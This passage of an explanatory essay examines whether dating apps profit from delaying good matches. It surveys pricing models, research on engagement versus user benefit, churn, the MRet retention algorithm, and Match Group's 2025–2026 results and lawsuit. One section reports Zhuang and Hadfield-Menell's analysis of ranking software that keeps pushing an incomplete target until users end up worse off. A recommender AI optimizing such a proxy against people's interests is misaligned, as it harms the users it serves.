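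Gieselmann suggests a few reasons why real platforms can't or won't use the prices in the top row. One is a limit on app payments, which Gieselmann puts at $999.99 per purchase in Apple's App Store. A lifelong partner may be worth much more than that to someone. But the limit can't explain why Tinder's most expensive standard plan costs far less, at $49.99 a month, and Groundwork Collaborative lists a price above the limit, $2,499.99 a month, for VIP membership of The League, a dating app that sells exclusivity. A better explanation seems to be that people are reluctant to pay a large sum online to a service they haven't tried.

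Platforms do charge different people different prices. When Tinder introduced its first subscription in 2015, it charged $9.99 a month to people under 30 and $19.99 to everyone else. It later agreed to stop pricing by age in California as part of a $23 million settlement. Groundwork Collaborative also cites a 2022 study by Mozilla and Consumers International, which found that people aged 30 to 49 paid on average 65% more for Tinder Plus than those aged 18 to 29. The argument needs prices that rise with the value of the partners a user receives, and these differences don't show that Tinder has such prices. An older user who pays more doesn't necessarily meet better-suited people.

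Advertising gives platforms a different reason to prolong a search. If everyone found a partner in one period, the platform would have to show them all of its advertisements in that period, and each additional advertisement would bring in less. Suppose advertising income equals the square root of the annoyance it causes. One unit of annoyance in a single period earns 1, but a quarter of a unit in each of four periods earns a total of 2. Gieselmann proves that immediate sorting is then no longer the most profitable rule if few enough users drop out. This matters much more for free job boards and small apps than for Match Group, which earns little from advertising.

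The objection from overconfidence does apply to subscriptions. Gieselmann adds some low types who believe they are high types and never learn otherwise. They turn down other low types, and high types turn them down, so they keep paying until they give up or meet someone elsewhere. To exploit them, the platform cuts the high types' fee from 4 to 1.78, so that both real high types and overconfident low types prefer to wait for a high type. With a 10% chance of dropping out each period, an overconfident user pays 16 on average and never finds a partner on the platform. About ten such users for every 100 low types are enough to make this strategy more profitable than charging the full value for an immediate match.

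Overconfidence also helps to explain why platforms charge by the month. Someone who thinks their chance of success each month is 20%, when it is really 10%, expects to pay a total of $100 at $20 a month but will pay $200 on average. They would refuse to pay $200 upfront. Gieselmann cites research on unemployed people, who overestimate how soon they will find work and don't revise their expectations enough as the search continues. The evidence that dating apps profit from overconfidence is weaker. Gieselmann mentions reports that under 10% of Tinder's users bring in a disproportionate share of its revenue, but heavy spenders may be richer or keener rather than overconfident.

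### Where the two camps' assumptions differ

| | Gieselmann's delay result | Antler and colleagues | Wittbrodt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes a good partner | Everyone agrees | Tastes differ | Everyone agrees |
| What the platform knows | Every user's type | Roughly who suits whom | Nothing until users choose an option |
| What it can charge | One fee, or fees below a limit | A fee for each return; the first search is free | A different fee for each pool |
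| What it controls | Whom users meet | Speed and accuracy of introductions | Whom users meet; speed only in an extension |
| What happens to couples | They leave for good | They may split up if they fit badly | They split up at random |
| Most profitable choice | Delayed or mixed matches | Fast introductions, poor information about fit | Sorted pools, sometimes without low types |

The main difference between the two camps is whether the platform can charge more for a better search. Gieselmann's platform can't when its fee is fixed, and the platform of Antler and colleagues can't for newcomers, who search for free. The timing of the fee matters less than the dating app paradox suggests, since Wittbrodt's platform sorts people even when only single members pay. The platform's knowledge of its users doesn't separate the camps, because Gieselmann's platform knows everyone's type and Wittbrodt's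 doesn't, yet both sort people properly when they can set the right prices.

Wittbrodt's model assumes that good and bad matches are equally likely to end, so a platform can't win back customers by introducing people who fit badly. Wittbrodt's result therefore doesn't cover this source of profit, which Antler and colleagues describe.

Wittbrodt's platform, like the other two, is a monopoly that keeps its promises. A member who paid to meet high types in the sorted pools would notice the first low type who appeared, so the platform would find it hard to cheat on whom it introduces. It could more easily cheat on how often it makes introductions, because a member who met suitable people less often than promised could easily blame bad luck.

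## The view that the fault lies in measuring usage instead of benefit

A third group of researchers assumes that the platform lacks good information about who suits whom, whereas in most of the models so far it has that information and decides how to use it. The company rarely finds out whether anyone ended up better off, so it trains its ranking software on swipes, clicks and messages. Users can then be harmed even if nobody at the company wants to delay them.

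Dating researchers have the same problem. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (2026) counts a "date" whenever two people like each other within two weeks of a recommendation. The researchers could not observe which of these pairs went on to a deeper relationship, so they picked one of each recipient's dates on a given day at random and assumed that it did.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

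Economists studied this problem long before recommendation software. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. In earlier models, pay affected only how hard people worked. Holmstrom and Milgrom add that it also affects how people divide their attention between tasks.

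Suppose a homeowner hires a builder who is content to work 40 hours for a fixed fee and will divide them between speed and care however the homeowner likes. The homeowner can check whether the job is finished on time but cannot measure care, and a job done without care is worthless. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder will put every hour into speed, because extra care earns nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract here is a fixed fee with no bonus. More generally, the case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the worker's time become harder to measure.

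The result depends on the two tasks competing. If teaching basic skills made it easier to teach creative thinking, paying for test scores would do less damage and might even help. On a dating app, prompting people to answer messages probably increases the number of both messages and dates, whereas showing them a steady supply of attractive strangers may increase only the number of swipes.

A fixed fee also works only because the builder will do some good work without a bonus. Ranking software can't rank people without a target, so even if a platform stopped tying its managers' bonuses to usage, it would still have to choose something for the software to maximise.

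### A user with two selves

Optimizing for what people do is the obvious choice for a platform, but it assumes that people do what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) examine what happens when that assumption is wrong. Their platform has no profit motive and aims only to make its users happy. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

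In the model, a person looks through a stream of items such as posts or videos. A deliberating self decides whether to visit and gets value from the items until it has had enough. An impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes. If the item appeals to it, the person goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Three numbers describe the content:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the deliberating self still wants more.
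- *q* is the chance, after each item, that it does still want more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

If the time each item takes would be worth 1 elsewhere, then on average

items viewed = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

benefit = (*v* − 1) / (1 − *q*) − *p* / (1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the items the person wanted. The second covers those viewed after the deliberating self wanted to stop, each of which wastes time worth 1.

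Suppose a platform starts with content that people view five items of, and then finds three ways to raise that to eight.

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Interesting for longer | 1.6 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |
| Interesting for longer, but worth less per item | 1.2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 1.6 |
| More moreish | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |

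All three changes produce the same usage record, although one helps the user, one hurts the user, and one removes the whole benefit. The platform could not tell from the average length of a visit which change it had made.

In the last row, the user's benefit is zero. If *p* rose any further, the benefit would become negative and the deliberating self would stop visiting, so usage would drop from eight items to none. A platform that makes its content more moreish until usage stops rising therefore ends up at the point where the user gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for content that differs only in moreishness. They get the same result when moreish content is also somewhat more valuable, except that the user's benefit may rise before it falls.

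They also show that whenever the most-used content is worse for users than the best available, it must either be more moreish or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per item. The second case can occur even if users have no impulsive self. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough.

Usage is a good guide to benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. For example, if *p* never exceeds 5% and every *v* lies within 0.05 of 1.6, a user who could have had a benefit of 3 from five items loses at most about 0.6 when the platform maximises usage instead. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings left users substantially better off than a single bestseller list did, although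 the gains were uneven.

### Rare favourites

Usage can also mislead when users know exactly what they want. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a platform that repeatedly shows a user two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items appeal moderately to everyone, while niche items appeal enormously to a few people and slightly annoy the rest.

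Suppose a popular item is worth 1 to everybody, and a niche item is worth 999 to one user in 1,000, its fan, and −1 to the others. Passing moods also affect what people choose. A user who sees two popular items picks one of them 84% of the time. If the platform replaces one with a niche item, a user who isn't a fan picks something only 76% of the time. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing anyone a niche item, which means it never finds out who the fans are.

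The proposed alternative, PEAR, starts by showing one niche item and one popular item. After every choice it updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items once the estimate falls below its starting value. A fan in this example picks the niche item practically every time, so one choice of anything else is enough to trigger the switch. For users who aren't fans, the switch comes after 1.1 rounds on average.

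| How much the platform values a choice in the next round, compared with one now | Change in engagement under PEAR | Change in users' benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |

So little is lost in the trial because it is over almost at once, while a fan benefits in every later round. Engagement also counts every choice equally, whether the item is worth 1 or 999. When the platform discovers a fan, its records show only that this user now picks something every time instead of 84% of the time.

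The 53% average gain in this example comes entirely from one user in 1,000, while the other 999 lose a little during the trial. Treating it as a large gain overall assumes that one person's enormous benefit can make up for many small losses. The conflict with engagement also depends on fans being rare. If more than about six users in 1,000 were fans, PEAR would raise engagement too, for a platform that values the next choice at 99% of the current one. Besbes and colleagues tried other distributions of taste, with a platform that knew none of these values in advance, and found a similar conflict when few people liked the niche items.

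The example suits dating better than videos. Most people who hope to marry are looking for someone who would be worth far more to them than the average popular profile, and a like looks the same in the data whether or not it leads to a marriage.

### Targets that leave something out

A company might respond by adding more measures to its target. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask whether that is enough if the target still omits something. One of their examples is a content platform whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The software's target includes only the first two. To represent limited attention and screen space, they cap the sum of the squares of the four scores at 100.

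Suppose the scores start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't fall below zero. The software raises the first two together at the expense of the others. At first the total rises, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four scores are 5. But the software's target, the sum of the first two scores, is then 10 and can still rise, so the software continues until the scores are about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0. The target and the total are now both 14.1, which leaves the total below the original 16.

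Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions this happens with every incomplete target, whichever measures it includes, and that the eventual loss has no limit. The things people care about must compete for something scarce, the software must keep pursuing a fixed target, and at least one thing the target omits must be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains.

The last condition is doubtful for a dating app, because users can delete it. As in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, someone who expects to be worse off than without the service will leave, which limits the loss to the time and fees already spent. The earlier part of the example is more worrying. The software's target rises throughout, so a company that saw users benefit when it adopted a measure couldn't assume they would still benefit later. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regularly revising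 the target can prevent the decline if the software works in small enough steps. But someone has to notice when the total has stopped rising, which again requires information about benefit.

### When people adapt to the ranking

So far we have assumed that the items stay the same whatever the ranking rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) let creators respond to the ranking. Creators can raise engagement either by putting effort into quality, which users like, or by using easy tricks such as sensational headlines, which users dislike.

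In the simplest case, tricks are free, all users are alike, and content that took no effort is worth 1 to them. If the platform ranks by engagement, creators compete by adding tricks until their content is barely worth opening, and the user's benefit falls to zero. If the platform recommends content at random, neither tricks nor quality improves a creator's chances, so creators invest in neither and the user's benefit is 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that ranking by engagement is also worse for users than random recommendation when tricks cost something, as long as users are alike and content that took no effort is worth having. With two kinds of user who differ in their tolerance for tricks, either method can be better for users.

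Ranking by engagement may also hurt the platform, even if it cares only about usage. When users differ enough, ranking by quality can produce more engagement, because it leads creators to make better content.

On a dating app, the creators are the users, who can retouch their photographs or hide what they are looking for. A video maker in this model gains from every recommendation, but a person looking for a partner gains little from a like from someone who loses interest at the first meeting. The clickbait result should therefore apply best to users who want attention or money from others. In Gieselmann's example, random introductions were also better for users than the most profitable rule, but the cause there was deliberate delay.

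### How far models of feeds apply to matching

All these models of ranking software concern content such as videos, where only the viewer chooses. A person who receives a like can decline it, as women can on the Japanese dating service described in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2026). A trial like PEAR's would therefore take up two people's attention, and the platform would learn less from it. If a woman accepts one like in ten, a man who has discovered exactly the kind of person he wants still needs ten likes on average to start one conversation.

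Users can also correct the software by refusing items. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) adapts the two-selves model so that the deliberating self decides whether to open each item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Suppose a tempting item holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. Software that maximises minutes will favour the rewarding item only if the user opens the tempting one less than 40% of the time. By refusing, the user gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, so only people who look far enough ahead will do it. Shirali finds that even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes correcting the software much easier.

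Dating apps already have such a signal, because users like or skip every profile. That should make their data more informative than data from a video feed that plays automatically. However, a refusal in Shirali's model earns the software nothing, whereas a skip on a dating app counts as a swipe and brings up another profile. If the company's target is swipes or advertisements seen, a skip shows what the user dislikes without penalizing the software for showing it. If the target were mutual likes, a skip would earn the software nothing. But *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) warns that signals collected in large volumes mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, and a quick decision about a photograph is probably such a reaction.

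Scarce attention creates a problem that even a precise measure of each person's benefit can't solve. Unlike a video, which any number of people can watch, a job can't go to all ten people who apply for it. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) points out that a recommender that ranks vacancies separately for each job seeker may send many of them to the same vacancy and change their chances of being hired. The platform has to choose recommendations for all job seekers together, for instance by limiting how often it recommends each vacancy.

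Scarcity makes usage a better guide to benefit in one respect. A video platform can show everyone the same popular items without reducing engagement, but a dating app that did this would send many likes to a few people who couldn't answer them all. The other users would get few mutual likes, and Kishimoto and colleagues found that such users were more likely to leave the Japanese platform they studied. A company that wants more usage of its dating app therefore has some reason to spread attention among more users.

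The biggest difference between a feed and a dating app is that success on a dating app ends use, because someone who finds a spouse leaves. In a feed, usage and benefit often rise together, since someone who enjoys a video can come back for another tomorrow. Usage tracks benefit when everything on offer is about equally valuable, and that condition fails badly when one introduction can be worth more than all the others combined. PEAR reduces engagement only a little in a feed because fans keep choosing niche items, but a dating app that helped each user find a rare favourite would lose them all.

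Departures are also harder to interpret on a dating app. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform can detect moreish content by checking whether visits get longer while fewer people choose to visit. But some people stop visiting a dating app because they have found partners, so the company would have to ask people why they left.

This limits how much the measurement view can explain by itself. It accounts well for a company that trains its software on likes because it has no better measure. But a company that recorded lasting matches accurately would also see that each one ended a subscription. It would then have to decide whether to pursue them anyway, which reopens the dispute about prices and profit.

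### Which self should count

The main objection to the two-selves model is that someone has to decide which self is the real one. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the deliberating self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Their formula counts anything the impulsive self enjoys after the deliberating self has had enough as wasted time. Three of the eight items in the last row of the table above fall into this category. If the person's enjoyment of each were worth 1, the same as the time it took, the benefit would be 3 instead of zero and the platform would have done no harm, but usage data can't show which figure is right.

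The choice is especially awkward in dating. A user may say they want someone their own age who hopes for children, and then like a series of people who fit neither description. The likes could be lapses, but they could also show what attracts the user, which matters in a partner. People can be wrong about who would suit them even after careful thought. A company that overrode users' likes for their own good could also defend almost any ranking as serving their deeper interests, and users couldn't inspect the ranking to check.

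One answer is to let users decide what benefits them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they want to spend on a platform and comparing the answer with the time they do spend. The gap measures moreishness by the user's own standard. They warn against simply minimising it, because people who never visit have no unwanted time. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) instead tries to separate lasting enrichment from instant gratification in its model of what people consume, so it must also define which consumption benefits users. Proposals to replace engagement signals in ranking must do the same.

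But the objection applies to only part of the view. The homeowner, the fan of niche items and the job seeker sent to a crowded vacancy each have consistent preferences, and the available measure is still a poor measure of their benefit. The two selves can also agree about what matters most. The self that enjoyed an evening of swiping and the self that regrets it may both have hoped to meet a partner.

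## Whether successful matches cost platforms users and revenue

The models of delay focus on the customers a platform loses when they find partners. In Gieselmann's model, users drop out at the same rate whether the platform matches them well or badly, so better matching never keeps anyone from quitting in frustration. If many real users quit because the app isn't working for them, a platform that improved its matching could lose more users to relationships and still end up with more customers.

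### Two reasons to leave

Customers may leave services such as weight-loss programmes, health care and online dating because the service worked. Dechant, Spann and Becker (2019), in *Positive Customer Churn*, call this positive churn, as opposed to negative churn, when customers leave dissatisfied. They point out that businesses offering such services are mistaken to treat all churn, or loss of customers, as a sign of dissatisfaction, as businesses usually do. Login records alone can't separate the two kinds, so the study combined observational data on 1,369 customers with survey answers.

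According to a summary on the blog Rimtailing (2020), online dating customers who sent many more messages than they received were less likely to leave because of success and more likely to leave dissatisfied. Customers who received many more than they sent were no more or less likely to leave for either reason. How attractive people considered themselves made no detectable difference.

A company that counted only total departures could miss this pattern. Suppose that of 100 users with balanced correspondence, 20 leave happy and 20 leave unhappy, while of 100 one-sided senders, 10 leave happy and 30 leave unhappy. Both groups lose 40 people. But the pattern doesn't prove that sending fewer messages would help anyone, because people whose messages go unanswered probably send more messages.

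How much revenue a platform loses from successful matches depends on how many users leave with a partner and how many give up. In the table below, users pay $20 at the start of each month. At the end of each month, a share *a* leave with a partner and a share *b* give up, so the average stay is 1/(*a* + *b*) months. The percentages are invented, with fewer people giving up as the matching improves.

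| Leave with a partner each month | Give up each month | Average stay in months | Income per user | Users who eventually find a partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 5.0 | $100 | 25% |
| 10% | 8% | 5.6 | $111 | 56% |
| 15% | 4% | 5.3 | $105 | 79% |
| 20% | 2% | 4.5 | $91 | 91% |

Moving from 5% to 10% raises income because the platform keeps more users who would have quit in frustration than it loses to new relationships. Beyond 10%, each improvement lowers income because too few frustrated users are left to keep. At the most profitable of the four levels, 44% of users still give up without a partner. A platform with these users would have good reason to improve a bad ranking, but only to a point well short of the best one. We therefore can't infer much about a good app from evidence that a poor one gains from better matching.

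Recommendations from happy couples change the calculation. If each person who finds a partner brings in *g* new users on average, who then behave in the same way, the total income that starts with one user is

income = monthly fee / [*b* + (1 − *g*) × *a*]

A successful departure now counts as only 1 − *g* of a loss. When *g* is 0.6, the two best rankings in the table each earn $200, more than the other two. If ten successful users bring in more than six newcomers, the best ranking earns the most and the conflict disappears. It is hard to know whether real couples recruit that many people, especially because newcomers may have several reasons for joining.

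### Ranking people so that they stay

Kishimoto and colleagues focus on frustrated users, especially those who left the Japanese dating platform after getting few mutual likes. A ranking that maximises mutual likes gives many of those likes to popular users, who would probably stay anyway. The researchers cite a 2023 field experiment by Chen, Hsieh and Lin as part of their evidence that this imbalance drives other users away.

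Their alternative is an algorithm called Matching for Retention, or MRet. It first estimates a retention curve for each user from their profile and history. The curve gives the chance that the user will stay, depending on how many mutual likes they have. When someone opens the app, MRet looks for the candidates with the largest total gain:

gain = rise in the viewer's chance of staying + rise in the candidate's chance of staying

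For example, suppose every user's chance of staying is 40% with no mutual likes, 60% with one, 70% with two, 75% with three and 85% with ten or more. A user with two mutual likes opens the app. The first candidate has ten mutual likes, and there is a 50% chance that this candidate and the user will like each other. The second candidate has none, and the chance is 30%.

A ranking that maximises mutual likes puts the popular candidate first. MRet instead ranks candidates by the expected increase in both users' chances of staying. A third mutual like would raise the viewer's chance of staying by 5 percentage points. The popular candidate has a 50% chance of a mutual like with the viewer, so they add 2.5 points for the viewer and nothing for themselves. The other candidate has a 30% chance, so they add 1.5 points for the viewer. They also gain 6 points themselves, because a first mutual like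 would raise their own chance of staying by 20 points. MRet puts this candidate first, with a total of 7.5 points against 2.5.

Choosing a whole list is harder because each extra mutual like usually adds less than the one before, so the value of the second name depends on the first. With 1,000 candidates and five places, there are almost a quadrillion possible lists. Instead of checking them all, MRet gives each candidate a single score and sorts by it. Kishimoto and colleagues prove that this maximises a lower bound on the true gain if no mutual like adds more than the previous one. In a test with 20 users on each side, small enough to check every possible list, the results were almost identical to those of the best lists.

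They then simulated a platform with 1,000 users on each side. At each of 2,000 steps, one user saw five recommendations, and every user had a 0.2% chance of deciding whether to stay, so a user who remained throughout made about four such decisions. They compared MRet with random lists, a ranking that maximised mutual likes, and FairCo, which gives people exposure in proportion to their chance of mutual likes.

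The match-maximising ranking produced by far the most mutual likes but kept about the same share of users as random lists. MRet kept the most users, with only about 70% as many mutual likes as the match-maximising ranking. FairCo kept fewer users than MRet because it did not account for differences in how many mutual likes the simulated users needed to be content.

The researchers repeated the comparison with data from the Japanese platform. They chose 1,000 men and 1,000 women with relatively many interactions, recorded who had matched with whom, and used a statistical method to fill in the missing values for pairs who had never interacted. To build the retention curves, they took 60,000 separate records, sorted men and women into five groups each, and calculated how often people in each group logged in again in March 2025 after receiving a given number of mutual likes in February.

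MRet again kept the most users, but this time the match-maximising ranking kept more than either FairCo or random lists. Most pairs of real users had no realistic chance of a mutual like, so spreading attention widely wasted much of it. A platform that wants people to come back next month therefore has some reason to produce mutual likes, provided it doesn't concentrate them on the same people. MRet needed only modest amounts of data. When the researchers estimated the retention curves from 2,000 records, MRet did at least as well as the match-maximising ranking, and with 16,000 it did about as well as it would have with the true curves.

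### What the simulations leave out

These results look like good news for users, since frustrating people seems to be a poor way to keep them. But the simulation with invented users could not have shown platforms losing users who find a match, because its retention curves rise with every additional mutual like, up to nearly 100%.

The real curves come from people who could have left because they found a partner, but they cover only one month. Someone who met a partner in late February might well have opened the app again in March to read messages or keep looking until the relationship became serious, and would then have counted as retained.

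The comparison with real data was also a simulation, because no users received MRet's recommendations. It assumed that giving a person more mutual likes would make them as likely to return as similar people who had collected that many on their own. But return rates could rise with mutual likes even if the likes had no effect, because keen users may both collect more of them and return more often. Suppose 90% of keen users and 40% of casual users return regardless of their mutual likes, and keen users make up 20% of people with no mutual likes but 80% of people with five. Then 50% of the people with none will return, compared with 80% of the people with five, but moving mutual likes from one person to another would not increase the number who return. Sorting people into groups helps only if the groups separate keen users from casual ones.

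Even if MRet works as intended, it could keep more users without creating more couples. If every mutual like had the same chance of becoming a relationship, the invented platform would produce about 30% fewer couples under MRet than under the match-maximising ranking. That assumption is probably too unfavourable to MRet, because someone with 40 mutual likes can't pursue them all, so another one helps them less than a first one would help somebody else. Spreading mutual likes more evenly could therefore create more couples from a smaller total, but the simulations don't measure what happens after a mutual like.

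More worryingly, MRet's formula could lead a platform to delay matches without any employee deciding to do so. Kishimoto and colleagues allow for a retention curve that peaks, after which more mutual likes don't help. A curve might turn down because people with many good conversations find partners and leave. If a sixth mutual like lowered someone's chance of staying from 80% to 75%, MRet would treat it as a loss and rank that person lower in other people's lists. The average curves from the Japanese platform don't show such a downturn, but a company that measured retention over a year instead of a month might find one.

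Retention also measures revenue imperfectly, because many people who log in pay nothing. The algorithm gives both sides of the market equal weight, but Kishimoto and colleagues note that men are often the ones who pay for online dating, so a platform might care more about keeping them. A woman's mutual likes would then matter to the platform mainly for their effect on the men she meets.

### An experiment on how choosy people are

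*Search, Selectivity, and Market Thickness in Two-Sided Markets* (Yu, 2018) gives some reason to doubt that losing a couple from the pool makes a dating app less useful to everyone else, and so adds to what a successful match costs the platform. Yu ran a field experiment on a large international dating app, with financial support from its owner. The experiment randomly varied how many potential partners and competitors users in two neighbouring countries believed they had.

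Users who believed they had 50% more potential partners became choosier. They were 3% less likely to like less sought-after people and 2.8% more likely to like more sought-after ones. They got fewer mutual likes because less sought-after people are the most likely to like them back. Users who believed they had 50% more competitors were 2.3% more likely to like less sought-after people and 4.5% less likely to like more sought-after ones, and they got more mutual likes. The amount of searching barely changed in either case.

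The experiment changed only some people's beliefs, while a real change in the size of the pool affects everybody at once. If men become choosier, for instance, women may become less choosy in response. Yu therefore used the results to estimate a model of how men and women respond to each other, and simulated an app with 25% more men and 25% more women. In small markets, men got 12% fewer mutual likes and women 18% fewer. In large markets, men got 0.4% more and women 6% fewer.

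If the effect also works in reverse, users who remain after a couple leaves may not be worse off, at least in mutual likes. This inference is tentative because Yu simulated growth, and people who find partners are unlikely to be a random sample of the pool. The app would still lose money if the couple had been paying. Yu recognises the same problem with the proposal to limit membership, which could help some users but might reduce revenue from premium subscriptions.

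In another of Yu's simulations, the number of women in small markets rose by 25% while the number of men stayed the same. Men got more mutual likes on average, but 7% fewer of them found a date, so a company that judged its app by mutual likes would have wrongly recorded an improvement for men. In large markets, however, the extra women increased both men's mutual likes and their chance of a date.

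To test directly how successful matches affect revenue, a platform could give some users a better ranking, find out why each of them left, and add up what they and any friends they brought in had paid. This would be difficult within a single city because anyone who pairs off with a person in the test group becomes unavailable to the comparison group, so the better ranking would affect both. Trying changes across a whole country avoids most of this overlap, and Match Group has done something similar with Tinder in Australia.

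### Match Group's turnaround

Spencer Rascoff became chief executive of Match Group in February 2025 and of Tinder that July. *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* (Umoh, 2026) reports that one of his first moves was to ask Tinder's employees what success looked like. He recalls blank stares. Those who did answer, including designers and engineers, often cited the quarterly profit targets the company had promised Wall Street.

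Rascoff introduced a measure called Sparks, based on conversations in which two matched users exchange at least six messages. Tinder had analysed millions of messages and found that conversations of this length were more likely to lead to flirting and plans to meet. The company also tracks Sparks Coverage, which measures how widely these conversations are spread among users.

On Match Group's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, transcribed by AlphaStreet, management described better "user outcomes" as the one goal all its brands shared. In that quarter's results, Match Group (2025) earmarked $50 million for testing "user-first features", marketing and expansion abroad. The company acknowledges a short-term loss of revenue, as one would expect if serving users better were costly. This doesn't show that couples were leaving sooner, because features can cost money in other ways, such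 as by removing something people used to pay for.

The Australian project has the same ambiguity. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Match Group (2026) reported encouraging signs for engagement and real-world outcomes there, with a "lower-than-expected revenue impact". This wording implies that the company expected the changes to reduce its revenue. Monthly users in Australia were down 12% year over year in January 2025 and 9% in December. The decline slowed modestly, but the company did not compare it with figures from a similar country.

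Some improvements seem to cost platforms little. Match Group also reported that Face Check, Tinder's facial verification feature, had cut interactions with "bad actors" by more than half where it was available, with minimal effect on revenue. Face Check addresses the adverse selection problem described in the opening section. Removing fake profiles makes the app more pleasant for everyone still searching, so it can keep users as well as help them find partners.

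Hinge is the strongest counterexample to the idea that successful matches must reduce revenue. In results published in August 2025, Match Group (2025) credited Hinge's new recommendation algorithm with a 15% increase in both mutual likes and exchanges of contact details since March. Exchanging contact details is much closer to a date than a mutual like is, and it often moves the conversation off the app. Yet Match Group reported that Hinge's direct revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 26% higher than a year earlier. In *Tinder Y/Y DAU and MAU Trends Improve as Turnaround Gains Momentum* (2026), Match Group reported revenue growth of 22% for Hinge in the second quarter of 2026.

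But Hinge was also expanding into new countries. In its newer European markets, monthly users grew by nearly half in 2025, and it launched in Mexico and Brazil. An app that gains customers this quickly can increase its revenue even if each one stays for less time. The figures show that better matching and rapid growth can happen together, but they don't show what Hinge's revenue would have been with the old algorithm.

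Tinder's results have been weaker. Umoh reports that mutual likes were up 14% from a year earlier and that more users were having conversations long enough to count as Sparks. But in the second quarter of 2026, revenue fell 1% to about $457 million, paying users fell 5% to 8.5 million, and daily users fell 4%. Match Group said the fall in daily users was the smallest in ten quarters. Sparks and Sparks Coverage were roughly unchanged from the first quarter.

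In the third quarter of 2026, the latest with company-wide figures, Match Group's revenue fell 2.5% from a year earlier to $891.2 million, according to FinancialContent's *Match Group’s (NASDAQ:MTCH) Q3 2026 earnings results* (2026). The number of paying users fell by 727,000, or 5%, to 13.8 million, while average revenue per paying user rose by 3% to $21.19. The operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose from 24.2% to 30.1%. Profit rose to $174.4 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Match Group, Inc. Q3 Profit Climbs* (2026). The company therefore became more profitable despite any revenue lost to the new features.

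The timing of Tinder's decline doesn't fit the dating app paradox very well, even though mutual likes have risen while paying users have fallen. Tinder's paying users had already fallen by 7% in 2024, before Rascoff arrived, and the company as a whole has been losing about 5% of its paying users a year for the past two years. The decline would probably have sped up if better matching were sending large numbers of happy couples away, or slowed markedly if it were winning back frustrated users. Neither has happened so far. The two effects may be cancelling each other out, or the extra mutual likes may not have led to many more relationships.

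Sparks can't settle this, although it is a better measure than mutual likes. Match Group itself calls Sparks Coverage an engagement metric. A user who has one long conversation a month for two years without meeting anyone adds to Sparks 24 times, while a user who starts a relationship after the first conversation adds to it once. Two people who swap phone numbers after four messages may not count at all. Tinder found the link between long conversations and plans to meet before it gave employees Sparks as a target, and the link may weaken if employees now find ways to prolong conversations that would otherwise have lapsed.

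Match Group still lists adjusted operating profit, profit margin and free cash flow among the main measures that determine management's pay. Managers can pursue both Sparks and profit if they believe that better conversations will eventually bring in more customers. But if they see better conversations reducing this year's profit, their pay gives them a reason to slow the work on improving them.

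### The allegations in Oksayan v. Match Group

On 14 February 2024, a year before Rascoff arrived, users filed a proposed class action against Match Group in a federal court in California (Law360, *Oksayan et al v. MatchGroup, Inc*, 2024). According to Top Class Actions' (2024) summary of the complaint, the plaintiffs allege that the company intentionally designed Tinder, Hinge and The League to make users addicted to paying for them. Match Group called the allegations "preposterous" and argued that the plaintiffs had agreed to arbitration when they opened their accounts.

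The allegation differs from the claim that the company withholds good matches. An app could encourage compulsive swiping through rewards and notifications while ranking people as well as it can. It could also profit from compulsive users even if successful matches cost it nothing, for example because couples brought in enough friends. So proving the allegation would not show that the company loses money when people find partners. Umoh describes employees at the same company as thinking mainly about quarterly profits, which could reflect neglect as well as deliberate design.

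No court has tested the allegations at a trial. Whitford (2024) reported in *Match Group addictive design lawsuit should be arbitrated, US judge says* that a magistrate judge sent the dispute to arbitration on 5 December 2024. The plaintiffs had argued that the arbitration agreement was void and unconscionable. According to Clarkson Law Firm's *Dating app class-action must go to arbitration* (2024), the ruling put the class action on hold and required users to bring their claims individually. No later ruling appears to have changed this. Arbitration is usually private, so even a successful claim might not reveal how the apps ranked users or what the company knew about why they left.

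## Whether competition and users' judgement keep platforms in line

The models of delay assume a monopoly, so users who dislike slow matching can only put up with it or leave. If a rival found them partners sooner, a platform that delayed good matches might lose more from customers leaving than it gained from longer subscriptions. But users will switch only if they notice that the platform is serving them badly and have a better alternative.

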